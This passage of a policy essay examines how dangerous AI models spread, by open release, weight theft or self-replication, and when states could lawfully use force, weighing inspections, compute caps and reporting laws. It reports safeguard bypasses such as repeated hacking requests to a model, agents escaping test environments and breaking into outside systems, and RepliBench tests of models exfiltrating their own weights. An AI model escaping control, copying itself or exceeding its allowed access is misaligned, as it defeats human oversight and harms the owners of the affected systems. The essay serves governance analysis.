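| The developer publishes the weights | No | Publication |
| Someone steals the weights | Only by recovering every copy | When the thief has a copy in safe hands |
| The model copies itself to other computers | Only while someone can find and shut down every copy | When the copies spread faster than people can remove them |

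### Access that a developer can withdraw

A developer that serves a model from its own computers can withdraw it at any time. Anthropic did so with two models in June 2026, three days after releasing them.

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share the same underlying system. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale on 9 June, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. On 12 June the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect at once and that the company had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government let some American organisations back onto Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable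 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

The government acted because researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic later tested a range of its own and other companies' models, some much weaker, and says that every one could produce the same demonstration. The company had an interest in playing down the problem, but it still trained a new filter, which it says blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also refuses more harmless requests.

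The episode is good evidence that a government can have a hosted model withdrawn worldwide within days, at least when the developer is on its territory. A foreign government could only have asked Anthropic or Washington to act. Washington did not have to show that anyone was planning an attack. A bill introduced in Congress that July, the Frontier Act, would go further and let the government suspend a model's development or deployment over an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*. In the bill, "imminent" describes the danger from a product, which is much easier to show than an imminent armed attack.

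A developer can also hold back part of a model, as OpenAI did with Astra's advanced hacking abilities. It planned to offer those abilities to defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue after the first testers had access. On 5 November, OpenAI introduced a specialised model, described in *GPT‑6 Cyber*. It first gave the model to a limited number of customers in a separate programme for people who test defences by attacking them.

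Such limits can fail. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get round the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests and its predecessor refused 59 per cent. At that rate, about 85 of every 1,000 attempts would get past Astra's own training, though OpenAI's additional filters and monitoring might catch some of them.

Withdrawing a model also does not recover what customers have already obtained from it. An exploit that someone wrote with Fable 5 on 10 June still worked on 13 June. Customers can copy some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights by training another model on its answers, a technique called distillation. Senior American officials accused the Chinese company Moonshot of doing this to build its model Kimi K3, and called it "stealing". Transformer notes that nobody knows how much of Kimi K3's ability came from distillation and how much from its developers' own ingenuity.

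### Weights that anyone can download

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up all of these controls. It can no longer monitor use, ban users, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models. Anyone can download a copy, pass it on and run it on a private machine. AISI calls the resulting risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible" when the model has dangerous abilities.

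A published model keeps its training to refuse harmful requests, but users can often remove it. AISI's testers got past the occasional refusals of DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open model, without removing this training, by repeating the hacking request a few times. Users do not necessarily need a data centre to run a capable model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics cards trail the best systems by a year or less.

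For an outsider, the window therefore closes when the weights are published. A hosting site might still be able to take the file down in the first few hours, but a single private download is enough to defeat that. Outsiders sometimes know the publication date in advance. When AISI wrote in July 2026, Moonshot had announced that it would publish Kimi K3's weights at the end of the month. A government that feared the model could have known when the window would close, which it could hardly ever know for a training run or a secret research project.

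Checks before release are also weakest for open models, where they matter most. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the White House's voluntary review of models for cyber risk reportedly does not cover open ones. Supporters of open models argue that defenders need them too. Hugging Face used an open Chinese model, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in.

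### How far open models trail closed ones

Researchers measure the gap between open and closed models by finding the older closed model that an open one matches. If an open model released in June performs like a closed model released in February, the open model trails by four months.

| Estimate | Ability measured | How far open models trail |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
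| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The May figure is an average for the period since January 2026, and Epoch AI bases it on an index that combines many tests. AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 short hacking tasks, from novice to expert level, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on these as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released four months earlier. The second is a simulated company network of about 20 machines that a model must take over in 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert around 20 hours. On this test, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

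AISI trusts the network test less because it has few such networks, and they lack the active defenders a real company would have. It also made no special effort to draw out the open models' best performance, so it may have slightly underestimated them. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found, in its own tests, that GLM-5.2 was similar to Opus 4.6 at hacking, though its overall performance was closer to that of a model from December 2025.

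It is less clear whether the gap is shrinking. AISI says it is, from a range of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Epoch's later figure for hacking is at the upper end of that range, but Epoch used different tests and a newer open model, so the two figures can't establish a trend. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis by the people who run the WeirdML benchmark, finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But it also warns that outside companies hosting the open models may run them badly, which would make the gap look larger than it is.

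Because open models trail, one developer's finding is also a warning about other developers' models, whatever the exact size of the gap. OpenAI first warned about Astra on 7 August 2026 and began releasing it on 3 September. If open models trail that release by four to seven months, one that matches Astra at hacking would appear between early January and early April 2027. That is 149 to 239 days after OpenAI's warning, much longer than the 30 days the neighbour in the invented case needed to respond.

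The dates are rough. AISI says its result does not predict whether open models will reproduce the unusually large jumps in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026, and Astra came after both. A chip shortage could hold back open developers. Transformer reports that DeepSeek's chief executive told investors he needed 200,000 of Huawei's latest chips to train a leading model and could get 16,000. A developer might also decide not to publish its model. The warning is evidence that an ability will probably spread, but not of who will publish or misuse it.

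That is enough for defensive work, such as OpenAI's use of GPT-6 Cyber to find flaws in widely used software before attackers do. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* relays reports that the model found at least 81 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser and that a search of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that most servers run, cost $1.2 million. Some security researchers complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue leave them worse off than attackers, who can use open models with the safeguards removed.

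Software repairs can help attackers. Firefox's developers publish a fix in their public code before the updated browser reaches users. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, had turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Defenders who use the warning period to repair software therefore also have to get the repairs to users quickly.

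### Stolen weights

The file that holds a model's weights is large, but its size does not protect it from theft. One of Alibaba's models has about a trillion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights. Stored at one byte each, they fill a terabyte, which a connection of one gigabit per second could transfer in a little over two hours.

A developer can lengthen that time by capping the total rate at which data leaves the computers that hold the weights. Answers to customers could still get through because they are mostly text and take up little space. At ten megabits per second, the same theft would take more than nine days, giving staff longer to notice it. Encryption, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists among the protections for Astra, also helps because a stolen file is useless without the key. But the weights have to be readable while the model runs, so a thief with access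 to the running system could still get them.

In a theft, the window closes when the thief has a copy somewhere the owner cannot reach. Even then, a theft may be easier to reverse than publication. An intelligence service that steals a model has strong reasons to guard it, so there may be only a few copies in a few buildings, and a government could in principle find them or bargain over them. If criminals sold the file or posted it online, the theft would be as irreversible as an open release. Outsiders would often not know which of these had happened, or even that the model had been stolen. Some victims of the 2026 break-ins took months to learn of them, and a careful thief could probably stay hidden for longer.

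Theft also makes watching the leading developer less useful, because a state could track one company's data centres and test results closely while a stolen copy of the dangerous model ran in another country.

### A model that copies itself

The word "escape" covers two different events. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) uses it for the summer's incidents, in which agents got out of a test environment and acted on other people's systems. A developer can end that kind of escape by shutting the model down, as long as the model still runs on the developer's computers. In a self-replication, the model also copies its weights elsewhere, and the copy keeps running after the developer shuts down the original.

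AISI's RepliBench suite, published in April 2025, tests the abilities a model would need to replicate itself. These are obtaining money and computers, getting the weights out of the developer's systems, installing them on a new machine, and keeping the copy running. The suite contains 86 tasks in 20 groups. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a pass rate above 50 per cent on 15 of the groups, and on 9 when AISI used only the hardest version of each. It could rent cloud computers and copy weights out past simple security, but it struggled with companies' identity checks on new customers and with setting up copies that would last.

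That mark is generous because it measures the chance of at least one success in ten attempts. A model that succeeds 7 per cent of the time on a single attempt has about a 52 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten. In a real data centre, the failed attempts might set off an alarm.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, put success on its self-replication tests at 5 per cent in 2023 and 60 per cent in 2025. But the institute thought a real attempt was unlikely to succeed, because the test conditions were controlled and simplified. The chance of success also falls with each step an attempt requires. A model with a 60 per cent chance at each of four independent steps would complete all four about 13 per cent of the time. However, these results predate the 2026 models, and a model as good at hacking as Astra would presumably find it much easier to steal its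 own weights than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did.

A copy also needs computers to run on. Holding a terabyte of weights in memory would take at least 13 Nvidia H100 chips, at 80 gigabytes each. The copy would have to rent or hijack those chips, and their owner would probably notice an unpaid bill or a machine that had stopped doing its job. The closing point therefore need not come with the first copy. If a model makes one copy a week and investigators can find and remove two, they can keep up. The closing point comes when the copies multiply faster than investigators can remove them, or move to computers whose owners cannot or will not turn them off. Nobody could observe that moment directly, and it would come sooner if a smaller version of the model could run on ordinary machines.

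### Which attack, and by whom

A developer that publishes a model's weights makes them available to everyone, including the citizens of any state that feels threatened, and has not chosen a victim. Publication does not meet the time-of-attack reading of imminence, because there is no attack. It does not meet the last-opportunity reading either, because there is no committed attacker, even if publication is certain to end the threatened state's opportunity to act.

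Kimi K3 illustrates the difference between a last chance to act and a legal right to use force. Its publication date was public in advance, and the American government was alarmed. If a last chance to act were enough by itself, it would have been lawful to use force against Moonshot in the weeks before publication. Washington reportedly debated sanctions, and Transformer argued for tighter controls on chips. One government's response to one model, which still trailed the American leaders, proves little about the law. But it fits the general view that making a dangerous tool available is not an armed attack.

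The situation is different when someone downloads a model and plans an attack with it. Suppose an armed group uses an open model to prepare malicious code against a country's hospitals. The group has a target and a purpose, and the country can ask when the attack will come and whether it will have another chance to stop it. Bethlehem wrote his factors for groups like this. The model is then part of the evidence about what the group can do, and a lawful response would target the group. Bombing the company that published the weights would not remove the group's copy of the model.

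Force against a developer after publication would also be hard to justify as self-defence, which must serve to stop or prevent an attack. Destroying the original data centre would remove one copy among thousands. The attacking state might say it wanted to prevent the next release or deter other developers. Lawyers would probably call that a reprisal, meaning force used as punishment, and most regard armed reprisals as unlawful.

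Stealing a model's weights is espionage, which states do constantly and do not treat as an armed attack, so the country that lost the model could not lawfully bomb the thief to get it back. It would need evidence that the thief was about to use the model in an attack. Force might still eliminate the stolen copies if there were only a few and the thief kept them in known places, but it could not eliminate published weights.

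An escaped model presents the opposite difficulty, because the danger may be real and growing while no one is attacking. Even if an accident can count as an armed attack, as some lawyers think, a state would still have to show that force was necessary. If copies were running in data centres in five countries without their governments' knowledge, each government would have its own reasons to switch off the machines once told. A state that bombed the data centres without asking could hardly claim that force was the only reasonable option. Its case would be stronger if a government refused to act and the copies there were damaging other countries' systems, but it would still have to explain how bombing one host would help while copies ran in the other four.

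The legal case for force is strongest when a hostile state deliberately releases a destructive system against a chosen enemy, because on the interceptive view the attack has then begun. Force could stop the state from sending out more copies or directing those already sent, but it could not remove copies already running on other people's computers. To prevent those, the victim would have had to know about the plan before the release.

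## How inspections and agreed limits would change the warning

A state could learn of a planned attack before release if outsiders had a right to inspect the laboratory. Inspections bring forward S, the day of the first specific sign, but do not slow the developer down. A training run that a company declares on its first day takes as many months as one it hides, and the weights can leave the building on the same date.

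### The invented case with inspectors

In the invented case, the neighbour sees the first specific sign of the planned attack on day 130 and is ready to act on day 160, ten days after the closing point. Now suppose the neighbour and the hostile government had signed an inspection agreement, with everything else the same. On day 95 the inspectors report that the model is practising against a detailed simulation of the neighbour's air defences, and that the army ordered this work for an attack.

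| | Without inspectors | With inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| First specific sign (S) | Day 130 | Day 95 |
| Earliest possible action (S + R) | Day 160 | Day 125 |
| Closing point (C) | Day 150 | Day 150 |
| Days on which force could still work | None | 25 |
| Lawful days on the time-of-attack reading | None | None |
| Lawful days on the last-opportunity reading | None | 5 |

The time-of-attack reading permits force only from day 195, so it does not permit force on any of the 25 days, and an even earlier report would not change that.

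The last-opportunity reading permits force only in the last five days, from day 145. From day 125 to day 145, the neighbour could stop the attack but has no right to use force under either reading.

The five-day window assumes that "about to" means five days. If the last-opportunity reading allows force up to *m* days before the closing point, the window is the smaller of *m* and C − S − R. With *m* at 5, a first sign on day 120 leaves no window, a sign on day 115 gives the full five days, and an earlier sign adds nothing. A state could claim all 25 days by setting *m* at 25, but its "last opportunity" would then last nearly four weeks.

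The earlier report still helps the neighbour a great deal, because it gives the neighbour 50 more days, from day 95 to day 145, to negotiate, seek sanctions or go to the Security Council. It also provides better evidence, because a government can publish a report from inspectors whom both sides accepted but often cannot publish a spy's. The extra time makes force easier to carry out, but it also makes force harder to justify as necessary, since other governments will ask what the neighbour tried during those 50 days.

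### A cap on computation

Inspectors need a rule to check against, and the easiest one to write is a limit on the computation in a single training run. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would ban runs above 10²⁴ operations. A state would have to report any run above 10²² operations before starting it, and hand over the training code, the data and an estimate of the run's size. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing.

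Other proposals set the limit much higher. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found four that would forbid training above a specific limit, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷.

A lower cap on training computation gives earlier warning. MIRI researchers calculate that 16 H100 chips would take about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations. At the same rate per chip, 100,000 H100s would reach that cap in under three hours, but they would need about 58 days to reach 5 × 10²⁶, the size of Grok 4's training run. An inspector who saw the developer cross the cap would therefore have almost two months before a model of that size existed. If the cap were 10²⁷, the same chips would cross it after about 117 days, by which time the developer would have done twice the computation used to train Grok 4.

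The cap in the MIRI draft is so low that it would forbid companies to train models like those many people already use. DeepSeek-R1, for example, which anyone can download, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. The draft describes its numbers as guesses.

Developers could also get round a cap with small further runs on an existing model or by training on a larger model's answers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a third way, having the model do more computation when it answers a question instead of during training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) adds that progress would continue through better data and algorithms if governments controlled only computing power. MIRI's draft would therefore also restrict some research, which is much harder to inspect than a building.

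### What inspectors could check in 2026

Ansari rated 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI hardware, ranging from usable now to speculative. He judged that governments could already use visits by human inspectors, but that meters built into the chips still need research. The meters would count operations, which would show whether a developer had kept to a cap. He cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to be in enough chips. If chip makers had begun when he published in April 2026, the meters would have become common between late 2031 and 2034.

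Checking a chip's location is easier. A server sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. Ansari reports an estimate that running such a system for several years would cost under $1 million. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates video inspection of data centres as relatively established, and short-notice requests for owners to return a randomly chosen chip as new. According to the paper, these methods detect violations but do not enforce anything by themselves. They would also show an inspector where the chips are, but not what the chips are doing.

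Software that analyses power use, network traffic and chip activity has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, according to Ansari, but only where the operator cooperated. Nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who disguises the work.

Even a program that classified computing jobs correctly 95 per cent of the time would raise mostly false alarms if few jobs were forbidden. Suppose that ten jobs in every thousand are forbidden training runs and that the program is equally accurate on forbidden and permitted jobs. It would flag about 59 of every thousand jobs, and about 50 of those would be permitted. Inspectors could visit to tell them apart, but a government that treated each alarm as a sign of attack would be wrong about five times out of six.

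Researchers are working on measurements that an operator would find harder to fake. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses the electric current an Nvidia H200 chip draws to check its owner's claims about what the chip is doing. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would record all the data entering and leaving a group of chips, so that both sides could check it later. The device is still a schematic design, and measuring the current on one type of chip is far from having a working system for a site with 100,000 chips.

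Because the technology is immature, MIRI's draft would keep inspectors on site. If they could not be sure what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would work at declared sites, because an operator can always cut the power. They are much less confident about undeclared sites, and could not rule out that a state could hide one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. At the upper end of that range, a secret site could repeat the Grok 4 computation in the same 58 days. The report on day 95 in the invented case therefore depends on the hostile government training its system somewhere the inspectors are allowed to go.

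Outside evaluators working inside the company could see things that chip meters don't measure, such as what an unfinished model can do and what its owners have asked it to do. Some companies already admit them, as Anthropic did with METR, but evaluators can work there only with the company's consent. METR published 85 days after it began work, so an evaluator working at that pace would have had to start on day 10 to report on day 95.

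An evaluator with treaty rights would be in a stronger position. Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China would place auditors in selected high-risk organisations, and reports based on their findings would go to the council that runs the agreement. Auditing a company that is trying to deceive the auditors is harder, however. Ansari cites researchers who think that the most demanding level of AI auditing, with short-notice visits and continuous checks for deception, is not yet feasible.

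### Reports that the law already requires

Some developers already have to report to a government.

| Law | What the developer reports | Who receives it | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | European Commission | Within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will |
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents involving the most capable models | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay |
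| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | California's Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days |
| California's SB 53 | Incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury | An appropriate authority, such as the police | Within 24 hours |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Safety incidents | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | Within 72 hours |

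SB 53 also requires the largest developers to send California a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. Most other AI rules apply only once a product is on the market.

The European notice could come very early, because developers plan their computing months ahead. A company may know before a run begins that it will pass 10²⁵ operations, and the two-week deadline for notifying the Commission starts then. In the invented case, the Commission could receive the notice well before day 95. But the notice would give the size of the run, which is not a sign of an attack. The AI Act also excludes systems used only for military purposes, so a hostile army would not have to report its project.

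The deadlines for incidents start when the developer discovers the incident. OpenAI took up to 54 days to record that its agent had broken into Australia's Medicare portal, and a 72-hour deadline would have started only after that.

The reports also do not go to the countries that might feel threatened. California can pass what it receives to the federal government, and the European Commission must publish a list of the models it classes as posing systemic risk. But none of these laws requires anyone to tell a foreign government about an incident, even if that government's systems were the target.

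An order from President Biden required companies to report large training runs to the federal government from October 2023 until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Ansari takes the order as evidence that such reporting is administratively workable. He also finds that the American, European and British approaches have all relied on companies' own figures, with no independent technical check. A company could therefore hide a run simply by not reporting it.

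### Breaking a limit or expelling inspectors

A breach of a treaty does not by itself permit force. The other parties may take countermeasures that do not involve force, and they may suspend or end the agreement if the breach is serious. A state that wanted to strike would have to argue that the breach is evidence of a coming attack.

A large training run has many possible purposes, but a secret run above an agreed limit has fewer, especially if the agreement offered a lawful way to request an exception. Expelling inspectors also cuts off evidence. On the last-opportunity reading, a neighbouring state could then argue that it must decide while it still knows what is happening, because its last chance to act may pass without its noticing.

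MIRI's draft goes further and would have the treaty itself treat any unauthorised development above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. A party could then use force, as a last resort, on "credible evidence" that someone is carrying out such work or "imminently intends" to. The draft cites the right of self-defence in the United Nations Charter, but what has to be imminent is a project that might end in a catastrophe, rather than an armed attack as in the law of self-defence.

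The history of nuclear inspections gives little support for treating a breach as a sign of imminent attack. North Korea expelled its inspectors in December 2002, announced the next month that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and tested its first bomb in October 2006. The expulsion was a good sign that North Korea wanted a weapon, but the country has never used one in an attack. Iraq obstructed inspectors in the 1990s, and the United States and Britain bombed it for this in 1998. Inspectors found no stockpile of banned weapons after the 2003 invasion, so Iraq's obstruction was a poor guide even to whether it had the weapons.

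A government might expel AI inspectors for ordinary reasons. Inspectors who can read a company's training code can learn its most valuable secrets, and those who know the layout of a data centre could help plan a strike on it. A developer might also exceed a limit by mistake, or because the two sides count operations differently.

Treating a breach as imminence would also put members of the agreement at a disadvantage. A member could face an airstrike for a training run that a non-member could carry out without breaking any rule. The MIRI proposal avoids this by permitting force against non-members too, but that creates a worse legal problem, because non-members never consented to force on their territory. A member has arguably consented in advance by signing, though lawyers dispute how far a state can do that and whether it can change its mind.

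A breach is therefore best treated as one piece of evidence. It would strengthen the evidence from an intercepted order to attack, because it would help show that the state was committed to attacking. Without such an order, it shows only that the state has broken the agreement.

The expulsion of inspectors can still give useful warning to a state that needs time to prepare. Suppose the hostile government expels them on day 94, one day before they would have found the army's order. The first specific sign then comes on day 130, as it would without inspections. But if the neighbour treats the expulsion as a reason to draw up plans and move forces, it may need only ten more days once that sign appears. It would then be ready on day 140 and have the same five lawful days, from day 145 to day 150, that the inspectors' report would have given it.

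The draft would also require an accused state to acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the council then ordered a special inspection, the state would have to open the site within 24 hours. A neighbour that complained on day 95 could in principle have inspectors at a suspect site by about day 101, early enough to pursue peaceful steps alongside its military preparations.

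The council is the weak point because it could order an inspection only if both of its initial members, the United States and China, agreed. Either could therefore block an inspection of itself, much as it can now veto a Security Council resolution.

### Whether threats can produce inspections

All of this assumes that rival states would let inspectors in. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to persuade them. Abecassis, in his paper for MIRI, argues that this is circular because a state cannot convincingly threaten sabotage over a line that it could monitor only with the inspections it is demanding.

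Abecassis sees one solution, which is to threaten targets the state can already see, such as ordinary data centres or sites unrelated to AI. He thinks that this would be unprecedented, that states would resist it as blackmail, and that nobody should readily trust information obtained this way.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence does not have to start with inspections. States already spy on each other's AI projects and prepare cyberattacks against each other's data centres, and security at most laboratories is lax. They say this gives a state enough knowledge to make a rough threat, which talks can make more precise over time. They argue that a threat can work without an exact line, and point out that no rival has tested how destructive a cyberattack on America would have to be to bring a nuclear response. They also think states will be slow to accept inspections without a strong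 reason, and that the fear of sabotage would give them one.

This breaks the circle if spying is good enough for a state to know roughly that a rival has a large and worrying project. The state could then press for inspections to learn the rest. Barnett and Scher point out that this depends on security at the leading projects being weak enough for rival states to see in, but strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing the models. The answer therefore gets weaker as developers improve their security, which they have other good reasons to do.

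Using deterrence to obtain inspections carries a legal risk. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if a state obtained it by threatening force in breach of the UN Charter. If a government won inspection rights by threatening to bomb a rival's data centres, the rival could later argue that the agreement had never bound it. A threat of sabotage that fell short of force would not raise this problem, and neither would offering the rival a benefit for joining. Under MIRI's draft agreement, for example, members could keep buying and using advanced chips under supervision, while states outside the agreement could not.
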